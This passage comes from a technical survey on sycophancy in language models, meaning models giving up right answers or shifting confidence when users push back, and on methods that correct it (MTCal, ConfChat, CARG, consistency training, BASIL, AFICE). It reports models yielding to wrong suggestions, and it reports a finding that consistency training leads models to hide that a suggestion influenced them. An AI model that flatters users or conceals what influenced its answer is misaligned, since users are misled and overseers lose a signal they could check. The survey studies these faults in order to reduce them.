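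Another doubt is whether MTCal detects anything more than a change of answer. In one example conversation, the user asks for the first monarch of the House of Lancaster and then objects three times. MTCal's confidence rises from 0.65 to 0.69 to 0.75 while the model sticks to Henry IV, and drops to 0.44 when it switches to Henry of Grosmont. This pattern is right because Henry IV is the correct answer, but a probe that only registered whether the answer had changed would produce it too. None of the eight messages was designed to correct a mistake, so a change of answer was usually a sign of error, which it wouldn't be with users who are often right.

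Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on trivia and tested it on science and search questions. They report that it did only marginally worse than a probe trained on the same dataset it was tested on, and clearly better than Platt scaling. But all three datasets consist of questions with short factual answers, and the follow-up messages came from the same list, so the experiment doesn't test whether the probe works under new kinds of pressure.

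### Taking the answer out of the conversation

If the conversation distorts the model's confidence, the answer can be scored from the original question alone, which requires no training. As described earlier, this removes most of the damage for Llama on trivia. For Qwen2.5 7B, the ECE of the second answer's likelihood was still 24.7 points when scored this way, because the model's likelihood was poorly calibrated to begin with.

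Apricot, an earlier method that Zhang and colleagues included for comparison, trains a separate small language model to predict accuracy. Given only the question and the second answer, it reached an ECE of 5.2 points for Llama and 11.7 for Qwen. MTCal's ECE was lower, at 2.3 and 3.1, but Apricot doesn't need the model's activations.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* proposes an even simpler method: presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking how likely it is to be right. On multiple-choice questions, this lowered the ECE by an average of 9.8 points for P(True) and 17.9 for a stated percentage, and by 7.7 and 8.7 points for GPT-5.2. This test favours the method because the models rated all four options, three of which are always wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence will help. However, the ECE also fell by 14.2 and 8.0 points on maths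 problems without fixed options. Nobody has yet tried the method on answers that a model adopted from a user. It could backfire there if the user has been insisting on the answer, unless the request starts a new conversation.

Changing the question put to the model can also help. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* introduces P(Sufficient), in which the model is asked whether the information so far is enough to establish the answer, instead of whether the answer is true, as in P(True). In a game where Llama 3.1 8B guessed a city from hints, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 35 points with P(Sufficient) and 67 with P(True). Both gaps are large, and the hints were truthful, so this is weak evidence about how the method would handle wrong suggestions.

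### Giving the confidence back to the model

So far the correction has affected only the number. Two other methods use confidence to make the model hold on to its answers.

*Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents confidence-aware response generation (CARG), which writes a confidence score next to each of the model's earlier answers in the conversation history. The model then processes these scores along with the user's next objection. In a test with eight different challenges in a row, GPT-4o's average accuracy was 74.8% with CARG and 71.3% without it. The test challenged only the answers that GPT-4o got right at the start, about 78% of the total, so the model kept roughly 96% of its right answers with CARG and 91% without it. It would have scored even higher if it had never changed an answer.

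CARG's scores are inflated because they average the log-probabilities of the answer and of the fixed words before it ("The correct answer:"). If the model is certain of those four tokens and gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.5, the score is $0.5^{1/5} \approx 0.87$. CARG may therefore work partly by showing the model a high number.

A follow-up with reasoning models fits that suspicion. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, found that CARG failed on these models and that random confidence scores worked better than the extracted ones. Extracted confidence hardly predicted whether an answer was right (AUROC 0.57). The reasoning models also had less room to improve, because eight of the nine were already more consistent than GPT-4o.

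ConfChat, from Zhang and colleagues, acts on the choice of words directly. For each token, it takes the five most probable candidates and asks MTCal how confident it would be after each one. The candidate's score combines the model's probability $\hat p$ with that confidence $c$:

$$s = 0.4\,\hat p + 0.6\,c$$

From the second turn on, ConfChat adds the candidate's score from the first turn, if it has one, and picks the candidate with the highest total. In the planet question, with invented numbers and each name as a single token, suppose the model gives "Saturn" a probability of 0.6 and "Jupiter" 0.3 after the user suggests Saturn, so it would normally give in. If MTCal's confidence is 0.3 for Saturn and 0.6 for Jupiter, their scores for this turn are 0.42 and 0.48. Adding first-turn scores of, say, 0.29 and 0.70 gives totals of 0.71 and 1.18, and the model stays with Jupiter.

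ConfChat raised first-turn accuracy by 1.3 points on average and kept it fairly stable over the following turns, more so than CARG or a prompt telling the model to be wary of the user. But the two methods also differed in their source of confidence scores. ConfChat used MTCal's confidence and CARG used raw likelihood, so it isn't clear how much of ConfChat's advantage over CARG comes from the better confidence scores. Carrying first-turn scores forward would also favour a wrong first answer over a user's correction, and the challenges in this experiment didn't test this.

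### What these methods require, and what they leave alone

MTCal and ConfChat need the model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI do not provide for their closed models. ConfChat also makes every answer slower because it evaluates five candidates per token. Platt scaling and SyRoUP can work from stated confidence instead, but SyRoUP also needs a label for each message that records whether the user suggested an answer and how sure they sounded. In the experiments, the researchers wrote the messages themselves, so they already knew the labels. A real system would have to recognise suggestions in ordinary conversation, and if it made a mistake, it would apply the wrong calibration curve.

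MTCal gives one number per reply, which doesn't help with a long answer that mixes true and false claims. Unless something like ConfChat intervenes, the model still switches from its right answer to the user's wrong one, and still gives the uncorrected number when asked how sure it is. An app might display 35% next to a reply that gives the model's confidence as 95%, and a user who copies the reply elsewhere copies only the 95%.

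## How does training a model to ignore suggestions work, and what does it do to confidence?

Developers can train a model to give the same reply whether or not a user suggests an answer, instead of correcting its confidence afterwards. Researchers have mostly studied this training as a way to stop models from giving up right answers, but it also affects their confidence.

### Training on claims with known answers

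An early method used claims that developers already knew to be true or false. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied Google's Flan-PaLM models, which have 8 to 540 billion parameters. All but the smallest nearly always rejected absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when asked neutrally, but tended to accept them when a user claiming to be a maths professor agreed with them.

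To train models to ignore users' suggestions, Wei and colleagues turned 17 public datasets into simple claims. For example, a film review that reads "this movie is great" and is labelled positive gives the true claim that its sentiment is positive and the false claim that it isn't. An invented user then agrees or disagrees with the claim, whether or not it is true, and the model learns to judge the claim by the label.

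The researchers first tested each model on 100,000 claims, shown without a user's opinion, and removed the ones it got wrong from its training data. They reasoned that a model can't learn to separate the truth from the user's opinion if it doesn't know the truth. After training with this filter, a 62-billion-parameter model rejected almost all wrong sums, but it behaved erratically on them when trained without it. The 8-billion-parameter model accepted every wrong sum with or without the filter. On questions of opinion, which have no right answer, the trained models were 4.7% to 10.0% less likely to repeat the user's view.

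The filter removes exactly the claims the model should be unsure about, so the training examples don't teach it to report low confidence. Wei and colleagues did not examine this drawback.

### Training on the model's own answers

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no labels because the training target is the model's own reply. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers the clean prompt, which is the question without a suggestion, and the developers save its reply. They then add a suggestion to the prompt and fine-tune the model to give the saved reply. In the planet question from the first section, the model would see "I think the answer is B" and learn to reproduce the reply in which it chose A.

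Let $x$ be the clean prompt, $\tilde x$ the prompt with the suggestion, $\pi_0$ the model before training and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. If $y$ is a reply sampled from $\pi_0$ on the clean prompt, the loss is

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the reply's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model finds its earlier reply likely even though the suggestion is now in the prompt.

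This loss doesn't depend on whether the reply is right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models this way in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, and only 45% of the target answers were right for one model and 53% for the other. The models therefore also learned to keep their wrong answers. That doesn't improve accuracy, but the training data still includes questions the model can't answer, which Wei and colleagues' filter removes.

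Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, half of them with written reasoning, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its ability to follow instructions. They picked the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested.

Training the model on its own replies also avoids teaching it to imitate a weaker model. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on replies from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it followed wrong suggestions more often than before. When it was trained on its own replies instead, its accuracy was 89.1%.

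### Three variants

BCT trains only what the model writes, and the suggestion may still affect the processing behind it. Irpan and colleagues therefore proposed activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal activations:

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \operatorname{average}_{l,t}\,\bigl\| h_{\theta,l,t}(\tilde x) - h_{0,l,t}(x) \bigr\|^2$$

Here $h_{l,t}$ is the activation vector at layer $l$ and token $t$. The subscript $\theta$ refers to the model in training, and $0$ refers to the model before training. The average covers only the tokens shared at the end of both prompts, because matching at every position made training unstable.

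Irpan and colleagues first checked, without training, whether matching activations helps. They copied the activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the prompt with a wrong suggestion, and it then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time instead of 49%. They expected ACT either to fail or to do much better than BCT, but the two reduced sycophancy about equally well.

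Another weakness of BCT is that the target replies are fixed before training starts. A model can learn their surface wording, do poorly on new prompts and lose other abilities. On-policy consistency training, which Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) introduced in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, has the model write a new reply to the prompt with the suggestion at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, then scores each token. The penalty for token $y_t$ is

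$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the model gives the user's option "B" a probability of 0.6, while the frozen copy gives it 0.1. The penalty is $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$, and training makes the model less likely to write "B" there. The average penalty is zero only if both assign the same probabilities. This method takes a lot of computing time. For sycophancy, Han and colleagues needed about 48 hours for three on-policy runs, compared with about 2.5 hours for six runs with fixed replies.

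The third variant deals with concealment. Replies to the clean prompt never mention a suggestion, because there was none, so BCT also trains the model not to mention one. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that when a model still switched to the wrong answer the prompt favoured, its reply mentioned the influence much less often after BCT. This removes one of the few signs that could alert a reader to the influence.

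Rate matching leaves the wording free and trains only how often the model gives the favoured answer. Let $p$ be the share of sampled replies that give this answer when the prompt favours it, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share on the clean prompt. With $T = 1$ for a reply that gives the favoured answer and $T = 0$ for any other, the reward is

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p).$$

If the model gives the suggested answer in 40% of replies under pressure and in 5% without it, each reply giving that answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and each other reply gets +0.14. Once the rates are equal, all rewards are zero. Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on only 64 questions, with 128 replies to each version of each question. Their prompts contained an argument for a wrong option instead of a user's opinion, and on these prompts rate matching reduced switching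 less than BCT did. Llama still mentioned the argument about as often as before, while gpt-oss mentioned it less.

### Answers before and after training

Irpan and colleagues tested BCT and ACT on five Google models, with Gemini's reasoning mode off. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and its accuracy without suggestions.

| Model | Avoids suggestion, before | BCT | ACT | Accuracy, before | BCT | ACT |
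|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

Accuracy hardly changes, and most models resist suggestions clearly better, but they are still far from ignoring them. A model that ignored suggestions would still sometimes pick the suggested answer by mistake. Gemma 2 2B is wrong on 39% of questions without a suggestion. If the suggestion is chosen at random from the three wrong options, it will match the model's own mistake on 13% of questions, so the model would score 87% if it ignored suggestions. BCT closed about a third of the gap from 49% to 87%. By the same calculation, it closed between 30% and 45% of the gap on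 each of the five models.

The other experiments found larger effects. Chua and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-3.5 picked a wrong option when the user suggested it. After training, this difference fell from 23 to 3 percentage points on 600 questions from datasets not used in training. Accuracy on prompts with no suggestion went from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the model's score on a general test of instruction-following did not fall. However, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake on purpose.

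Han and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, NVIDIA's Nemotron 30B and gpt-oss-20b on 14,222 pairs of prompts and tested them on 6,000. On average, the models gave the suggested wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after training on fixed replies and 8.1% after on-policy training. Training on fixed replies lowered gpt-oss's scores by 15 to 35 points on three benchmarks of science, maths and instruction-following, while on-policy training lowered them by about 7 points at most.

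Because these studies differ in models, data and tests, their numbers don't show which method is best. Gupta and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,213 questions with BCT, ACT, rate matching and a method that matches attention patterns. All four made the models give up fewer right answers, and accuracy on clean prompts fell by at most 5 points. On Llama, the share of right answers given up fell by 51 points with rate matching, 32 with ACT, 28 with attention matching and 20 with BCT. On Gemma, BCT did much better and removed at least three quarters of the capitulation. (Right suggestions lost influence too, and the gains were weaker for other kinds of suggestion. Later sections take up both problems.)

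Some of the improvement doesn't come from training on suggestions. As a control, Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma on its own answers to prompts without suggestions, and this achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction. The same control made Llama follow suggestions more. Chua and colleagues' control lowered GPT-3.5's figure from 23 points to 16. An experiment without such a control can therefore overstate how much the model has learned to ignore suggestions.

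### Why calibration would carry over

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as a failure of invariance, in which the output changes when an irrelevant part of the input does. If training made both the answer and the confidence invariant to a wrong suggestion, calibration would be the same with or without one.

To see why, let $A$ be the model's answer to a question $q$, $C$ its confidence and $Y$ its correctness (1 or 0). Suppose that for every question

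$$P(A, C \mid q, \text{wrong suggestion}) = P(A, C \mid q, \text{no suggestion}).$$

The user's suggestion doesn't change which answer is right, so $Y$ depends only on the question and the answer. The pair $(C, Y)$ then also has the same distribution in both cases, for each question and for all questions together. At every confidence level $c$ that the model uses, it follows that

$$\frac{P(Y=1,\, C=c \mid \text{wrong suggestion})}{P(C=c \mid \text{wrong suggestion})} = \frac{P(Y=1,\, C=c \mid \text{no suggestion})}{P(C=c \mid \text{no suggestion})}.$$

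Each side is the accuracy of the answers given with confidence $c$. The ECE, the Brier score and the AUROC depend only on confidence and correctness, so they don't change either.

The same holds for any miscalibration the model already had. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 42 points for Gemma 3 4B, and perfect invariance would leave that figure unchanged when users suggest wrong answers to the same questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that training will keep damaging calibration as long as developers optimise for accuracy and don't measure calibration. Pres and colleagues treat calibration as a separate kind of consistency, between how a model describes itself and how it behaves.

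Calibration depends on which answers get which confidence. Suppose a model reports 0.9 confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 right, then reports 0.5 on another 50 and gets 25 right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Under pressure from users, it still gets 70 right and still reports each confidence 50 times, but now 25 of the answers at 0.9 are right and 45 of those at 0.5 are. Accuracy and average confidence are the same as before, but the ECE is 40 percentage points.

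Training should also leave the model's behaviour on clean prompts unchanged. BCT, ACT and on-policy training aim at the original model's behaviour, but rate matching compares the model with its own current behaviour on the clean prompt, which can drift. After rate matching, Gupta and colleagues' Gemma answered D on 54% of questions without a suggestion. In some earlier runs, the model had collapsed to giving the same letter every time. Suggestions never change such a model's answer, but the model is useless, and its confidence would be calibrated only if it fell to match the new accuracy.

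If a suggestion still changes the answer or the confidence on a share $\delta$ of questions after training, it can change accuracy and the Brier score by at most $\delta$ each, because every question scores between 0 and 1 on both. After Han and colleagues' on-policy training, answers with and without the suggestion agreed more than 88% of the time. Suppose the other 12% go from right to wrong, each with a confidence of 0.9 before and after. The squared error on each of those answers rises from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds about 0.10 to the Brier score. This assumes that confidence in the 88% stays the same, which Han and colleagues did not test.

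### Which kind of confidence each method preserves

The methods train the model to match different targets, so even with perfect training they would protect different measures of confidence. The table follows from the losses above and contains no measurements.

| Method | What training matches | Confidence preserved if the match is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| BCT with randomly sampled replies | Probabilities of whole replies | Answer likelihood, and stated confidence if the replies contain it |
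| BCT with the most likely reply | One reply per question | None |
| ACT | Activations on shared prompt tokens | Likelihood of the reply's first token, and probes on the shared tokens |
| On-policy training | Probabilities of whole replies | Answer likelihood, and stated confidence if the replies contain it |
| Rate matching | Frequency of the suggested answer | Only the probability of that one answer |

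In BCT, the way developers sample the target replies affects the model's confidence. Suppose the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.6 on the clean prompt and is right 60% of the time on such questions. If developers sample replies according to the model's own probabilities, about 60% of the targets contain the preferred answer, and the loss is lowest when the model gives it 0.6 again. If they always take the most likely reply, all the targets contain the preferred answer, and the loss pushes its probability towards 1. The model would then resist suggestions well but become overconfident by up to 40 percentage points.

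Chua and colleagues sampled replies according to the model's own probabilities, as did Gupta and colleagues. Han and colleagues instead took the most likely reply for the fixed-reply training they compared with their own method, so that training may have damaged answer likelihood more than BCT has to. Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT makes replies less varied, but they base this on refusals of harmful requests, and variety in wording differs from confidence in an answer.

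If ACT makes the activations at the last prompt token match perfectly with and without the suggestion, the suggestion can't change a lettered answer given straight away, because those activations determine the probabilities of the reply's first token. A confidence written later in the reply is less protected, since the model can still draw on the suggestion as it writes. Rate matching constrains the model less. If the model picks the user's option 5% of the time with and without the suggestion, it meets the training target even if the suggestion has shifted probability from the right answer to another wrong one. Imran and colleagues note that the method could match a whole distribution instead of one rate, and in principle this could include the stated confidence.

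None of these experiments measured calibration with and without suggestions, so we can only infer from the training objectives that calibration is preserved. The developers trained the models on replies that gave an answer, often with reasoning, but did not ask for a confidence level. A trained model may therefore reject a wrong suggestion but still lower its stated confidence, or accept the suggestion and state high confidence. The training also does not protect P(True), which comes from a separate question that was not part of the training.

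### When the clean answers already have the fault

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on clean prompts. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it does not. They first made open models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on maths conversations in which the user gave a correct answer and the model confirmed it. After this fine-tuning, the models confirmed wrong answers too. They then applied ACT and BCT to these models, in 20 runs each.

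ACT made the models confirm wrong answers 18.8 percentage points more often on average, and reduced the behaviour in only 2 of the 20 runs. BCT increased it by 10.0 points on average and reduced it in 7 runs, a result that could be due to chance. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the starting models, since the replies that an already sycophantic model is trained to copy are often sycophantic themselves. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In their printed example, the clean prompt only asks for a calculation, with no claim to agree with, so the model must have picked up a more general habit of approving.

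The danger is probably smaller for ordinary chat models. Across the consistency methods that Africa and Mani compared on Llama 3.1, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base models but barely changed in the instruction-tuned ones. Pres and colleagues still cite the result as a warning, and Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training.

The same order makes sense for confidence. If a model is overconfident on clean prompts and its target replies state a confidence, training will copy the overconfidence to prompts with suggestions. Developers could first calibrate the model on ordinary questions, for example with a reward like RLCR's, and then generate the targets.

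## Can a model be trained directly on its confidence under suggestions?

Developers could in principle fine-tune a model on its own graded answers to questions asked with right, wrong and no suggestions, then check whether its stated confidence is calibrated in all three cases. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest is MTCal, the probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on graded answers given after pushback, but it leaves the language model unchanged. Other experiments fine-tune the model for different purposes. One trains it to state probabilities that are consistent with each other, and three use its uncertainty to teach it when to keep an answer.

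### What a direct test would involve

Most of what this training would need already exists. The data could be questions with checkable answers, each asked once with no suggestion, once with the right answer suggested, and once with a randomly chosen wrong answer suggested. Sicilia and colleagues built their test data this way and varied how often users were right by discarding some of the suggestions. All three versions of a question would have to go in the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the model could learn an answer from one version and repeat it on another.

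The label would be whether the model's final answer is right, whatever the user suggested. Kapoor and colleagues used separate models for answering and for estimating confidence, whereas here one model would do both. It would also have to keep producing new answers during training, because if it learns to give in to the user's suggestions less often, the confidence it learned from its early answers will be too low for its later ones.

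For the reward, developers could take the one that Damani and colleagues designed for ordinary questions and average it over the three versions:

$$J = \sum_{s} w_s\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,y_s - (p_s-y_s)^2\,\bigr], \qquad s \in \{\text{none, right, wrong}\}$$

Here $y_s$ is the correctness of the answer (1 or 0), $p_s$ is the stated confidence and $w_s$ is the share of training questions with that kind of suggestion. This trains the answer and the confidence together. A second run could keep the answers fixed and train only the stated confidence by minimising $(p_s-y_s)^2$. That run needs no reward for correctness, because the model can't improve its score by switching to a worthless answer. Comparing the two runs would show how much of any improvement comes from resisting suggestions and how much from better calibrated confidence.

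The shares $w_s$ affect what the model learns. Suppose it ends up giving the user's answer after 90% of right suggestions and 40% of wrong ones. If half of all suggestions are right, 69% of these adopted answers are right:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.69$$

If only a fifth of the suggestions are right, the figure is 36%. A model trained with the first group of users would be badly overconfident with the second. The training data should therefore include users of varying reliability, preferably with prompts that indicate how reliable each user is.

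The same example shows why a separate score for wrong suggestions can be misleading. Every answer adopted from a wrong suggestion is wrong, so the only calibrated confidence for those answers alone is 0. A model that can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones can do no better than report 0.69 for both. This makes it perfectly calibrated over the whole mix, but 69 points overconfident after wrong suggestions and 31 points underconfident after right ones. A model can get a low calibration error after wrong suggestions by recognising them as wrong, but also by reporting low confidence whenever a user suggests anything. The test should therefore report the ECE over a realistic mix of suggestions. For wrong suggestions alone, it should report the share of right answers the model abandoned, its average confidence in the answers it adopted and its average confidence in the answers it kept.

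| Group | Suggestions in training | Reward | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | None, right and wrong | Correctness and calibration | Does the method work? |
| Ordinary calibration | None | Correctness and calibration | Is calibration on plain questions enough? |
| Resistance only | None, right and wrong | Correctness | Does confidence improve without being trained? |
| Wrong suggestions only | Wrong | Correctness and calibration | Does the model just learn to distrust users? |
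| Probe | None, right and wrong | Calibration of the probe | Is fine-tuning better than a cheaper correction? |

The fourth group has a precedent. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compares models trained only to resist, only to accept, and to do both, and reports that training only to resist destroyed a model's ability to accept right answers. A model with a similar fault in its confidence would automatically become less confident after any suggestion. The experiment would also need a group trained for the same time on neutral data, like the one Sahoo included, because further training can change calibration by itself. All groups trained for calibration should use the same reward, because Tan and colleagues found that even among rewards a model can't easily exploit, some leave it relatively overconfident and others relatively underconfident.

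A thousand test questions per version would be enough to detect only large effects. If the answers fall into ten bins of 100, the measured accuracy in a bin where about half the answers are correct has a standard error of 5 points. Even a perfectly calibrated model could then show an ECE of about 4 points by chance.

### BASIL: probabilities that fit together

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) trains the probabilities a model states when a user gives an opinion, but judges them against one another rather than against the truth. These probabilities are also about an outcome in the world, such as whether a negotiation ends in a deal, rather than about whether the model's own answer is correct.

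They call the outcome $X$ and add a piece of evidence $E$, for example that both sides are willing to compromise. In separate prompts, the model estimates how likely $X$ is before the evidence (the prior), how likely $E$ would be if $X$ were true and if it were false (the two likelihoods), and how likely $X$ is given $E$ (the posterior). Bayes' rule says what the posterior should have been:

$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \text{not } X)\,(1-P(X))}$$

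Suppose the model gives a prior of 0.4 and likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.2. The formula then gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12), or about 0.67. A model that states 0.80 has over-updated, or moved too far in response to the evidence, and one that states 0.55 has under-updated. This check doesn't require knowing whether the negotiation ended in a deal, so the method also works for questions with no agreed answer. Atwell and colleagues used it for forecasts of conversations, moral judgements, and judgements of whether some behaviour is socially acceptable, with the country as the evidence.

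To measure a user's influence, they ask for the posterior in three ways. The neutral prompt mentions nobody's opinion. In the second, a named third party believes that $X$ will happen because of $E$. In the third, the user says "I believe" instead. The shift due to the user is the difference in log-odds between the last two:

$$\Delta_{\text{user}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{user}}}{1-p_{\text{user}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{third}}}{1-p_{\text{third}}}$$

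Comparing the user with a third party separates the effect of evidence from the effect of deference. The same opinion should carry about the same weight whether it comes from the user or from an unknown third person. If the model shifts its confidence more for the user, the extra shift is sycophancy by this definition.

The comparison with the neutral prompt is harder to interpret. In the version where the model gives a percentage directly, the neutral prompt includes an instruction to suppose that $E$ happens, while the other two prompts mention $E$ only as somebody's reason for a belief. A change in the posterior could therefore come from the opinion or from doubt about the evidence. The comparison between the user and the third party doesn't have this problem, because those two prompts differ only in who holds the belief.

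All six models in the main comparison shifted their stated confidence more in response to the user's opinion than to a third party's. The extra shift, in log-odds, was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.08 for GPT-4o mini, but 1.16 for the very small Llama 3.2 1B. If a model would say 50% after hearing a third party's opinion, an extra shift of 1.16 means it would say 76% after hearing the user's.

### When a user's push makes the error smaller

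A user's opinion can bring a model closer to the Bayesian value by accident. In the example with a Bayesian posterior of 0.67, if the model under-updates to 0.55 and the user's opinion then pushes it to 0.65, its error falls from 0.12 to 0.02. If the model starts at 0.80 and the same kind of opinion pushes it to 0.88, its error rises from 0.13 to 0.21.

Atwell and colleagues report this pattern in most of their models, and call the first case a compensatory distortion. Part of the finding is pure arithmetic. If an estimate is already above the Bayesian value and the user pushes it higher, the error must increase. (The fall in the other case isn't guaranteed, because the user could push the estimate well past the target.)

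An average can therefore hide the damage a user's opinion does. Atwell and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 1B for each estimate five times and measured error as the root mean square difference between the stated and the Bayesian posterior, on a scale from 0 to 1. The user's opinion changed the model's overall error by only 0.006, but the error rose by 0.135 where the model had over-updated and fell by 0.146 where it had under-updated.

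### BayesSFT and BayesDPO

Both of BASIL's training methods get their targets from the model's own estimates, so they need no human labels. For BayesSFT, Atwell and colleagues chose 200 cases from each of the three tasks, taking those where the model's neutral posterior was closest to the Bayesian one. They fine-tuned the model on these 600 examples to give the same posterior under all three prompts. For BayesDPO, they showed the model two candidate posteriors at each step and marked the one closer to the Bayesian value as better.

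They trained only Llama 3.2 1B, the model with the largest shift. The table gives the shifts in log-odds, first for a single estimate and then for five sampled estimates per question. "Total" is the shift from the neutral prompt to the user's opinion.

| Model | Total, single | Due to third party | Due to user | Total, five samples | Due to third party | Due to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
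| Untrained | 1.16 | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| BayesSFT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| BayesDPO | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

(An appendix to the paper puts the total single-estimate shift after BayesSFT at 0.030 instead of 0.776. The larger figure is probably right, because it matches the sum of the two parts.)

BayesSFT reduced the shift due to the user by about 90%, but this gap between user and third party narrowed largely because the model became more responsive to third parties. The untrained model had ignored third parties when giving a single estimate, while after BayesSFT a third party's opinion alone would move its estimate from 50% to about 66%. The total shift fell by only a third with single estimates, and it grew by half with five samples.

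BayesDPO had the smaller effect on the user's share in the single-estimate test but better results overall. It reduced the total shift by 40% with single estimates and by 32% with five samples. With single estimates, its shift towards third parties was not statistically significant.

When Atwell and colleagues sampled five estimates, both methods also lowered the Bayesian error, with and without opinions in the prompt. But in cases of over-updating, a user's opinion raised the BayesSFT model's error by 0.216, compared with 0.135 before training. The paper also describes no separate test set. If the 200 training conversations came from the 500 used in the experiment, the model may have memorised some of the answers.

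BASIL's training target is also in tension with Atwell and colleagues' premise that a user's opinion can be evidence. BayesSFT trains the model to state the same probability whether or not anyone has given an opinion, and the Bayesian value in the formula depends only on $E$. A model that learned this target perfectly would ignore every opinion, including an expert's. To avoid that, the model would have to estimate how likely the user is to hold the opinion if $X$ is true and if $X$ is false, and include both likelihoods in the calculation.

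### Why coherence is not calibration

A model can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still be badly overconfident. Suppose it gives a prior of 0.9 to outcomes that happen only 30% of the time, and then sees evidence that is twice as likely if the outcome will happen as if it won't. Its odds go from 9 to 18, so it states a posterior of 0.95, which is correct given its prior. But the true odds go from 0.43 to 0.86, a probability of 0.46. The model's Bayesian error is zero, but it is overconfident by nearly 50 percentage points.

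When Atwell and colleagues asked untrained models directly for a percentage, the models' priors had an average Brier score of 0.296, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Training a model to be consistent with such priors doesn't correct them.

They did correct the priors separately with isotonic regression, a form of post-hoc calibration that fits a curve of any shape as long as it never falls. This lowered the Brier score to 0.158. They then multiplied the odds of each posterior by the same factor as the odds of its prior:

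$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\text{odds of corrected prior}}{\text{odds of original prior}}$$

In the example, correcting the prior from 0.9 to 0.3 would correctly lower the posterior from 0.95 to 0.46. But the correction can't reduce the user's influence. It multiplies the odds after a user's opinion and the odds after a third party's opinion by the same factor, which cancels when one log-odds is subtracted from the other. This is consistent with the results for the BayesSFT model, where the shift due to the user was 0.120 before the correction and 0.114 after it.

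Atwell and colleagues report no Brier score or ECE for the fine-tuned models. Their datasets have right answers only for the priors, so they could not have checked the posteriors against the truth. BASIL gives evidence that training can change how much a small model's stated probabilities follow a user, but none about whether the new probabilities are accurate.

### AFICE: keep the answer if confidence is high

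Developers can use a model's confidence to decide which behaviour to reward, instead of training the model to state that confidence. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called AFICE in *Aligning Large Language Models for Faithful Integrity Against Opposing Argument*. They want a model to defend its answer when it is confident and concede when it is unsure.

AFICE first estimates how much a model's answers to a question vary. Its measure is semantic entropy, which is low when sampled answers mean the same thing, even in different words. Calculating it directly for every question is slow, so Zhao, Deng and colleagues trained a small network to predict it from the model's activations, using the first 60 tokens of 20 sampled answers. They then combine it with $\hat\rho$, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the model finds this particular answer likely compared with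 its other samples:

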